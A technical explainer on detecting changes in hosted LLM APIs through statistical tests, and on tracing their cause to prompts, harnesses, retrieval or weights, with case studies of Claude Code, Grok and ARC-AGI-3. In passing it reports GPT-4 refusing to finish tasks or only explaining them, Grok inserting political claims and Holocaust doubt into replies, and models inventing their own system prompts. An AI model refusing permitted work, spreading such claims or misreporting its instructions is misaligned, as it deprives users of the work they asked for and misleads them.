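The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The intervals for the first two methods overlap considerably, so the overall lead in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Logprob tracking was also much better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected a change when 1 in 1,024 weights was missing, whereas the algebra questions did so only when 1 in 16 was missing, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

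All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one of the models, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

### What the monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then applied their statistic, S, to the hourly replies from their 189 commercial endpoints across ten providers. They compared each group of 24 replies with the next 24 and flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They did not use a p-value threshold of 5% because it would allow more than 200 false alarms a day across that many endpoints.

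The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints and work out to slightly under one per endpoint per year. This is probably an undercount. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens became, on average, about 2.7 times more or less likely, and a single step of fine-tuning, which the method could often detect on the benchmark, would typically change their probabilities far less. There was also no independent record of how many of the 37 were real.

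Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can change how it serves the model, even though anyone can download the original weights. The high proportion is not surprising, because most of the sample was probably open-weight. The endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI, which mostly offer closed models, made up less than a quarter of the total monitoring time. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

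The method only works where the API returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, the researchers found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned them. Providers can also interfere with the method unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token test impossible there.

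Looking only at the first token misses some changes too. A provider could shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them, and the first token might stay the same. A monitor on the API would also have missed the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, which came from the product around the model. A shift in the probabilities that follow the letter "x" is no evidence that the model has become worse at programming, and the tester has to give it programming tasks to find that out.

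### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that achieves similar sensitivity without log probabilities. The method searches for "border inputs", which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

At a low temperature, such a tie is very fragile. If only two tokens matter and the first one's score is higher by d, its probability at temperature T is

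P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With an exact tie, d is zero and each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose a small parameter update raises the first token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, its probability rises only to 50.2%. At temperature 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to over 99.99%, where a handful of requests is enough to notice that the second token no longer appears.

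Without a tie, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. If the first token already leads by a full point, it wins practically every time both before and after the update. In general, when an update changes the gap by δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of one request is

δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

where p is the first token's probability. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter while T² shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. When one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T² and the ratio falls to zero. The paper proves the general version of this for any number of tokens.

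Exact ties are common enough to find in practice, though in theory they should be extremely rare. The researchers attribute this to rounding and to the nondeterminism of the servers. This noise interferes with other tests but is useful here, because it lets an endpoint alternate between two tokens even at temperature zero.

In the first stage of the method, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer, which are called border inputs. They then send each border input 50 times to record how often each token appears. In the second stage, they send five border inputs three times each at regular intervals and compare the frequencies with the recorded ones. One border input would not be enough, because three draws from two equally likely tokens all come out the same 25% of the time.

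On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models and altered versions were different.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the recorded frequencies for at least four days and then stayed far from them for at least four more. This criterion excludes brief glitches, but it also excludes any change in the first or last few days.

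One of the eight changes matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. None of the 37 earlier detections was confirmed this well. But replacing the whole model is about the largest change a provider can make, so this detection doesn't show that the method can detect a small update on a live endpoint. Two other changes, to a DeepSeek model at other companies, may be related to a similar redirection that Together AI announced on 23 January.

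Border inputs don't exist on every endpoint, or at least are not always easy to find. In a later search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one on 78%. The search failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. Border inputs also don't carry over from one model to another, so the tester has to search again after a model is replaced. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids the search by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

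### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues compare longer passages of text. In their main experiments, they gave a model 25 prompts and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If A and B are the two sets of answers, the test statistic is

(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

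If two answers from the same set share 12 tokens on average, but an answer from A and one from B share only 10, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The statistic should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. This kind of statistic is called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed weights and against watermarking, which subtly alters a model's word choice so that its text is recognisable later. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also scored poorly on TinyChange, but many of the changes there were far smaller.

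In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would typically produce only one or two such results. A provider could have served a compressed version from the first day, so a difference from the published weights doesn't show that an endpoint has changed. To detect a change, the tester has to compare the endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones.

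Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test for a provider that might try to cheat. A provider that notices someone sending the same prompt ten times could send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The tester therefore sends each prompt to the API only once, and uses prompts from real conversations. The tester also runs the genuine model on their own computer and collects 100 answers to each prompt. They score every answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the genuine model, and note where the API's answer ranks among the 100.

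If the API is serving the same model, its answers should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 100 prompts, about ten of its answers should land in the most surprising tenth of the ranking. If 25 do, the API is probably serving something else.

This test was usually better than MMD at detecting weights compressed to 4 bits, but neither could reliably detect compression to 8 bits. The test is also less affected by trivial differences in format. One provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position, and MMD reported a difference in every trial. After the researchers put the space back, MMD reported a difference in 21% of trials. The tester needs a genuine copy of the model, so the test doesn't work for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

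Dima and colleagues need nothing but text. They calculate a simple feature of each answer, such as its word count, and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of answers in each set with at most x words, the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

A test on word counts can detect a change in the spread of lengths even if the average stays the same. Researchers mixed texts from two older OpenAI models in different proportions to see how small a shift the test could detect. With 22,000 texts in each set, it detected every shift of three percentage points and 84% of two-point shifts. With 11,000, it missed all the two-point shifts. Collecting that much text every day would be expensive. A company could use answers it already has, but then a change in what its users ask could look like a change in the model.

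| Method | Access needed | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| Border inputs | First output token | $2.20 a year, hourly | Endpoints with no border inputs or with hidden reasoning |
| Model Equality Testing | Repeated answers | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year, hourly | Very small changes |
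| Rank-based uniformity test | One answer per prompt and a copy of the weights | 100 API answers and 10,000 local ones | 8-bit compression; all closed models |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Text only | Thousands of answers | Changes that leave the chosen feature alone |

An agent's choice of tools can matter more than the wording of its answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to these choices and counts two results as similar only if the agent picked the same option for the same type of request. MMD then measures the distance between two tables of how often the agent picked each option.

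A developer who wants to monitor an endpoint continuously can best use the cheap tests as a first alarm, checking log probabilities where the API offers them and border inputs elsewhere. If these tests detect a change, a larger test on the developer's own tasks can show whether it matters.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Dima and colleagues added a line to a Llama model's system prompt that called it "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and told the model to ignore the line. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The test detected a clear change, although the weights were the same. In one of the 37 changes found by logprob tracking, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because the provider had altered the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back.

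Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish between causes of change, because any systematic change can matter to people who rely on an endpoint. They think providers should disclose such changes whatever the cause. When an hourly test detects a change, an investigator can still compare its approximate time with changelogs and release dates.

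## Ruling out prompts, settings and product code

Once a test has confirmed that the answers changed, the text and settings that reach the model are a good place to look for the cause. Developers can't inspect the weights of a closed model, but they can save every request their product sends and compare old and new requests word for word.

### Comparing requests

The developer should record the full request as it leaves the harness: the whole context, including tool descriptions, and the model's name, temperature, reasoning effort and any special headers. The product's source code is not enough, because the harness fills in some of the text only when it runs. For example, many open-weight models come with a template that writes today's date into the system prompt, so the same code sends a different prompt every day. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, checked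 eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that none fixed this date by default.

A comparison program can then list every line that differs between an old request and a new one. To find out whether the differences change the output, the developer sends both recorded requests directly to the endpoint, bypassing the product. The developer should send both on the same day, and repeat each enough times to tell a real difference from random variation.

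| Result of the replay | Where the cause probably is |
|---|---|
| The old request gives the old behaviour and the new request gives the new behaviour | In the request |
| Both requests give the new behaviour | In the serving stack or the weights |
| Both requests give the old behaviour | In code that handles the answer afterwards, or in something the recording left out |

The third result can also mean that the provider has already fixed the problem. With an agent, each request depends on earlier answers, so the developer can replay the recorded conversation up to the point where the agent went wrong and ask only for the next step.

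Even a direct request may contain text that the developer never sees. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 empty in *Dating the Model*, the model could still give the date because OpenAI's servers had added it to the request. So if both requests give the new behaviour, an edit to this hidden text is another possible cause.

People who use a finished product have fewer options. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so users can try an old version and the new one on the same task, though this won't reveal a setting that Anthropic controls from its servers. Anthropic's public changelog also helps them match a change in behaviour to a version. One listed update changed some users' saved choice from Claude Fable 5.1 to the general name "fable", which could later give them a different model without their choosing it.

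### Removing one instruction at a time

If the replay suggests that a change in the request is responsible, the developer can run an ablation, which means removing one difference at a time and rerunning the same tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model, tasks, stopping conditions and all other instructions the same in both versions, and analysing the results in pairs. If one version also gets extra retries or a larger context, the developer can't tell which difference mattered.

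Testing every line separately is slow when a prompt has changed a lot. If 16 lines are new, the developer can remove eight, check whether the old behaviour returns, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. Four rounds are enough if a single line caused the change.

This shortcut, like removing lines one by one, can fail when one line's effect depends on another. Suppose two new lines both ask for short answers, and the success rate has fallen from 70% to 67%. Removing either line leaves the rate at 67% because the other still shortens the answers. Removing both brings it back to 70%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives a related example, in which retrieval helps only if a summariser compresses the results. Removing retrieval therefore measures what it contributes alongside that summariser, and the result may not apply to another product.

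Shortening the prompt can also change results, regardless of which text is removed. *VibeMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, examined 62 cases in which records of earlier sessions contained lines that resembled instructions and were suspected of confusing the agent. Deleting those lines raised the number of successful runs per case, out of four, by 0.60, while deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it by 0.48. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from having less text. A developer who had tested only the first deletion would have attributed it to removing the instruction-like lines.

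Large ablations, like daily testing, produce false alarms because they involve many comparisons. Testing 16 lines on five evaluations already makes 80. A promising result needs a second run on new tasks.

### The Claude Code decline of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published an explanation that attributed the decline to three changes in the product and said the model had stayed the same. All three changes would have been visible in a record of the requests.

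| Dates | Change | Sessions affected | What the request would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Those that used the default | "Medium" in place of "high" |
| 26 March to 10 April | Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Those that had been idle for over an hour | An instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning |
| 16 to 20 April | Limits on the length of answers | Those with the new system prompt | New lines in the system prompt |

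Anthropic made the first change on purpose. It lowered the default effort from high to medium because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. The company announced the new default in a dialog box and later added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, it restored high effort and set an even higher default for the newer Opus 4.7.

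The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the prompt cache no longer held the conversation and the servers had to process it all again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this work by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current step. As the model lost more of this record, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes that the deletions also stopped the prompt cache from working properly, and that this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

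The third change came with the launch of Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

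These problems looked like one general decline because they affected different people at different times. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started fresh sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and left sessions open overnight would have had one problem from 4 March and two from 26 March. Users who compared their experiences online reported different symptoms and dates, but nearly all of them could agree that Claude Code had got worse.

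Readers can also use the dates to check Anthropic's account. None of the three problems was active between 10 and 16 April for users who had installed the update. If those users kept complaining at the same rate that week, something else was probably wrong too. A count of complaints alone wouldn't settle this, since people often post days after they first notice a problem.

Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API was unaffected. Developers who call the API directly use the same models without Claude Code, so if the weights or the servers had got worse, the answers they get should have got worse too. Comparing the API with Claude Code works best on identical tasks, and it leaves out developers who used Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, because the three changes also affected that.

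The result also depends on what someone sends to the API. A simple programming question would have shown no fault. An exact copy of a request from a resumed Claude Code session would have reproduced the second problem, because the request included an instruction to discard the earlier reasoning. An investigator who saw the bad answer might have blamed the API, even though it had correctly followed a faulty instruction.

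Several things hid the bug from Anthropic's testers. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public. An internal experiment with message queuing on the server made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displays thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so testers could miss it even in the public build. The bug also got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

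Idle sessions are normal for some users, although Anthropic called them a corner case. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. If 20% of a product's sessions go idle and their success rate falls from 70% to 50%, the overall rate falls by only four points, even though the product is much worse for people who often leave sessions idle.

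The early evaluations of the length limit missed its effect because they covered too little, and a drop of this size is hard to detect anyway. If success falls from 70% to 67%, a test that gives each version different tasks needs nearly 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or say how many tasks it contained. The drop appeared with both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both may have done the same tasks, in which case the two results aren't independent. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt performance in combination with other changes to the prompt, so removing it from a different prompt might have had less effect.

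Running the test on both models mattered because Opus 4.7 and the length limit arrived on the same day, 16 April. A user who switched models that day got new weights and a new instruction together, and couldn't have separated their effects by comparing that week's work with the previous week's.

Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually. Gradual release also makes it easier to tell whether a new prompt caused a change in behavior. If a random tenth of users get the prompt first, the company can compare them with everyone else in the same week, when the model, the servers and the mix of tasks are otherwise the same.

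### Doubts about Anthropic's account

This is the company's own account, and nobody outside has access to the requests, server records or weights needed to check it fully. Trust was already low. According to Nolan, Anthropic's earlier messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit".

Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who thought the company had deleted old reasoning to cut costs and used speed as an excuse. Anthropic admitted to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever intentionally degrading its models. This dispute is mostly about motive, and even if the commenter is right, the cause was in the product code and the weights hadn't changed.

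One user claimed that instructions to be brief stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't match the April instruction and may be older. The user's workaround improved the answers, which InfoQ takes as proof that Anthropic's diagnosis is right. But the workaround targeted five different failures at once, so the improvement doesn't show which instruction had caused them.

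Users also reported that Claude Code was handing tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper Claude model, more often than they expected. Anthropic didn't mention this in its explanation. If the reports are right, a model with different weights was doing some of the work, even though nobody had retrained anything, and the recorded requests would name Haiku as the model.

The three changes also leave some of the shortening unexplained, because the AMD log analysis found shorter thinking before any of them. Adaptive thinking, which bcherny named as a possible cause, is missing from Anthropic's later list, possibly because Anthropic didn't consider it a fault. It still belongs on a user's list of possible reasons the answers changed.

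Some of the evidence against Claude Code doesn't show that it declined in March. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.5 and around 30% for OpenAI's models. The gap may be a good reason to prefer OpenAI's models, but Claude's rate hardly differs from one model to the next.

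The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes a pattern in which apparent declines in a model often turn out to be caused by changes in tools or infrastructure. It therefore makes sense to check the harness first. But the pattern doesn't show how often changes in the weights are responsible, because outsiders mostly learn about the cases that companies choose to explain.

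### Grok's edited prompts

A single instruction can also change what a chatbot says about politics. In February 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly stopped using sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee who had added an instruction to ignore such sources. He said xAI removed the instruction as soon as users began to point it out, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*.

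In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the instruction applied "even if the query is unrelated".

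Users had good reason to suspect an inserted instruction in Grok's prompt before xAI confirmed it. The behaviour began suddenly, and one topic kept appearing in answers to unrelated questions. Training could in principle produce the same pattern, so the answers alone couldn't prove that the prompt had changed. Asking Grok to repeat its instructions wouldn't have proved it either, because a model can make up a plausible prompt.

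A later case was less clear. Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews and said that numbers can be manipulated for political purposes. xAI eventually blamed the edit of 14 May for this too. But its statement had described the edit as an instruction about one specific response, and it isn't obvious why that would affect an answer about the Holocaust. Someone with the old and new prompts could have tested the explanation by asking Grok the same question with each.

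After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring and stricter reviews. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that whoever made the May edit had got around the existing review process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI later reversed further prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses. By then, outsiders could read the published prompts instead of relying only on the company's description of them.

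Publishing the system prompt lets people compare versions line by line, but an employee who secretly edits the live prompt doesn't have to update the copy on GitHub, so an edit like the one in May could still go unseen. Grok's context also contains the posts it is replying to, which can change its answers even if the system prompt stays the same.

### How much a harness can change a score

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

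The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. In it, the model decides which notes to keep as it plays and has to rely on them later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to summarise conversations that get too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
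|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, maximum and high. With both harnesses at the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to over 80 points at low effort. The higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster on games that the model solved with both harnesses.

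The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the harness. Reducing it from high to medium, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, lowers Astra's score by 16 points with the Standard harness but by less than two with the Provider Adapter. These results come from games and a different company's model, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the loss in Claude Code. But they show how a company could test a lower setting in one harness, find little harm, and then cause a large decline in another.

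Two months earlier, OpenAI had examined why its GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later results for Astra were consistent with this finding.

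Discarding the reasoning closely resembles what the Claude Code bug of 26 March did. In both cases the model could still see what it had done but had lost much of its reasoning about why. OpenAI changed two settings together, so its result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to test how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Comparing scores from different harnesses is not a reliable way to measure progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison too. With the Standard harness for both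 models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

### The date in the prompt

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave shorter answers and sometimes explained how to do a task instead of doing it. One popular theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and that the date in its system prompt made it do the same.

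Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this through OpenAI's API. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other December, and collected 477 answers with each. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. His p-value was below 0.00003%. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported the result at the time but called the theory "not proven".

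Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch had used a t-test although the answer lengths aren't normally distributed. van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 lengths are usually close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not.

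The failure to replicate the result isn't decisive either, although people often cite it as a refutation. According to Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, one attempt used only 80 answers per month and got a p-value of about 9%. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 630, so if his 5% difference were real, a test with 80 answers per month would detect it only a little more than half the time.

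A bigger weakness is that Lynch compared only two months. Even if "December" did make the answers shorter than "May", that could be a quirk of those two words. A winter effect would have to appear in other cold months too, and fade in spring. Answers that are 5% shorter also wouldn't explain why GPT-4 refused to finish some tasks. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November. Users were already complaining in November, so new weights are at least as good an explanation as the season.

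Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later ran nine models with every date in 2024, changing only the date. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems. But accuracy on the multiple-choice questions showed no general trend over the year, and its median correlation with date was 0.02. When one model did better than usual on some date, another was about as likely to do worse as better. These results make a shared seasonal pattern less plausible, although the study didn't repeat Lynch's test because it measured accuracy, not length.

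The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates also exaggerates what a tester would normally see. When Zahran and colleagues compared random pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026, the scores typically differed by about two points, but 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing the batch size. Someone who checks individual answers could easily mistake these switches for an update to the model.

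Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's API on seven consecutive days in December 2025. Its score on a set of difficult science questions varied by up to 4 points between days, while two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. They attribute the variation to the date. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have changed something else on its servers between days, and a customer can't keep those servers unchanged during a test.

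With an open-weight model, the tester can set the date by hand and record it with the results, as both studies recommend. When Zahran and colleagues fixed the date and the rest of the setup, repeated runs gave exactly the same text. A product in daily use usually needs the real date, but the developer can put the same date into the old and new requests before replaying them, then repeat the comparison with a few other dates to check that the result doesn't depend on the date chosen.

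## Ruling out retrieval and stored memory

Comparing old and new requests can show that the context now contains different documents or notes, but not why the harness selected them. Retrieval and stored memory both work in several steps, and a change at any step can alter the answer even if the instructions, settings and weights stay the same.

### How retrieval works and how it drifts

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions from its internal documents. Before anyone asks anything, the software cuts the documents into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the software stores these lists in an index. When a question arrives, five things happen:

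1. **Query.** The harness or the model decides whether to search, and writes a search query.
2. **Search.** The embedding model turns the query into numbers, and the software finds the passages with the closest ones.
3. **Ranking.** A second model often puts these candidates in order of relevance.
4. **Insertion.** The harness adds the best few passages to the context.
5. **Answer.** The model reads the context and replies.

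In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) describe a typical retrieval set-up that they used to build a benchmark. The passages are 500 tokens long and overlap by 50. The search returns ten passages, GPT-4o scores each from 0 to 10 for relevance, and the three highest-scoring go into the context.

| Step | What can change | How to check |
|---|---|---|
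| Query | The model searches more often or words its queries differently | Log every query, and every decision not to search |
| Search | New or deleted pages, a rebuilt index, a new embedding model | Run the old query on a frozen copy of the index |
| Ranking | A new ranking model or rule | Give the same candidates to the old and new rankers |
| Insertion | The number, length or order of the passages | Compare the recorded contexts |
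| Answer | The model, its instructions or its settings | Give today's model the old passages |

Small changes in the early steps can reverse an answer. Suppose the index contains two versions of a refund policy, an old one that allows 30 days and a current one that allows 14. The old version scores 0.82 for similarity to the question and the current one scores 0.80. If the harness inserts only the top passage, the assistant answers "30 days". A new embedding model might score them 0.79 and 0.81, and the assistant would answer "14 days" even though nobody edited either document.

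A frozen copy of the index makes it easy to diagnose whether retrieval caused a change. The copy should include the passages, their embeddings, and the versions of the embedding and ranking models, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The web can't be frozen, but a developer who uses web search can save the text of the results with each answer.

A new instruction that makes a model search more often will also make it seem better informed, even if the search engine returns the same pages as before. Anthropic tests whether Claude searches when asked about elections, because Claude's training data ends at a fixed date and it needs web search to find out about later events. For the US midterms, the company used more than 200 prompts, each in three versions.

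### Questions about events after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Questions about later events can test retrieval because the weights shouldn't contain the answers. For example, a tester could write 100 such questions and ask them in January and again in June, with search on and off.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Search on | 40% correct | 90% correct |
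| Search off | 4% correct | 4% correct |

The 4% of questions the model gets right without searching are probably lucky guesses. Because this figure hasn't changed, the model can't have learned the new facts, and retrieval explains the rise in overall accuracy from 40% to 90%. The search engine may have found better pages, or the model may have searched more often. If it gets 94% of questions right when it searches and 4% when it doesn't, an increase in searches from 40% to about 96% of questions would account for the whole rise.

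A steady 4% doesn't completely rule out new weights. An updated model might write better queries or read the results more carefully, which would raise its score only when search is on. To check, the tester can give June's model the passages saved in January. If it gets about 40% right, the change in passages explains the higher score. If it gets about 90%, the cause is something that affects how the model uses passages, such as its weights or instructions.

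Switching search off in an app may also change the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompt it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats may get different instructions. Testing through the API avoids this problem because the tester can keep the system prompt the same with search on and off.

If accuracy without search also rises, from 4% to 60%, the model may have learned, but the system prompt could also have supplied the facts, as Claude Opus 5's did for newer models and the events of June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* show that even this smaller model's prompt of 9 November 2026 states the model's name and lists the other models in its family.

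The tester can repeat the questions through the API with no system prompt. If accuracy falls back to 4%, the extra knowledge came from text the app added. If it stays at 60%, new weights are the most likely explanation, although a provider can add hidden text to API requests, as OpenAI did with the date.

The topics of the improved answers also help identify the source. A system prompt holds only a limited number of facts, usually about the provider's own products and a few major events. If the model can suddenly answer questions about football results, films and local elections, a system prompt is an unlikely source.

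A prompt can also change how a model handles facts missing from its training data. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, an Anthropic model couldn't give accurate information about the new date because its training data ended in April. Anthropic then made the cutoff clearer in the system prompt and the user interface. After a change like this, a model's answers may include more warnings that its information is out of date, which a tester could mistake for better judgement acquired in training.

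### Finding the passage responsible

When retrieval has changed an answer, the developer usually wants to know which passage did it. The simplest test removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score of passage i = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

If the answer has a probability of 80% with all the passages and 10% without the third, the third passage scores log 8, or about 2.1. A passage scores zero if removing it doesn't change the probability.

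This takes one run of the model per passage, which gets expensive when the context is long or the developer wants to test single sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost by removing random groups of sentences. They record the probability P of the original answer each time, and fit a simple formula:

log( P / (1 − P) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the context and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

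The method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial APIs hide. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers models whose probabilities are hidden. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead covers how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of removing each passage.

These methods look for the text that caused an answer, whereas a citation usually only points to text that agrees with the answer. For example, if a model misreads a passage and gives a wrong date, no passage supports that date, but removing the misread passage should still make the wrong answer less likely.

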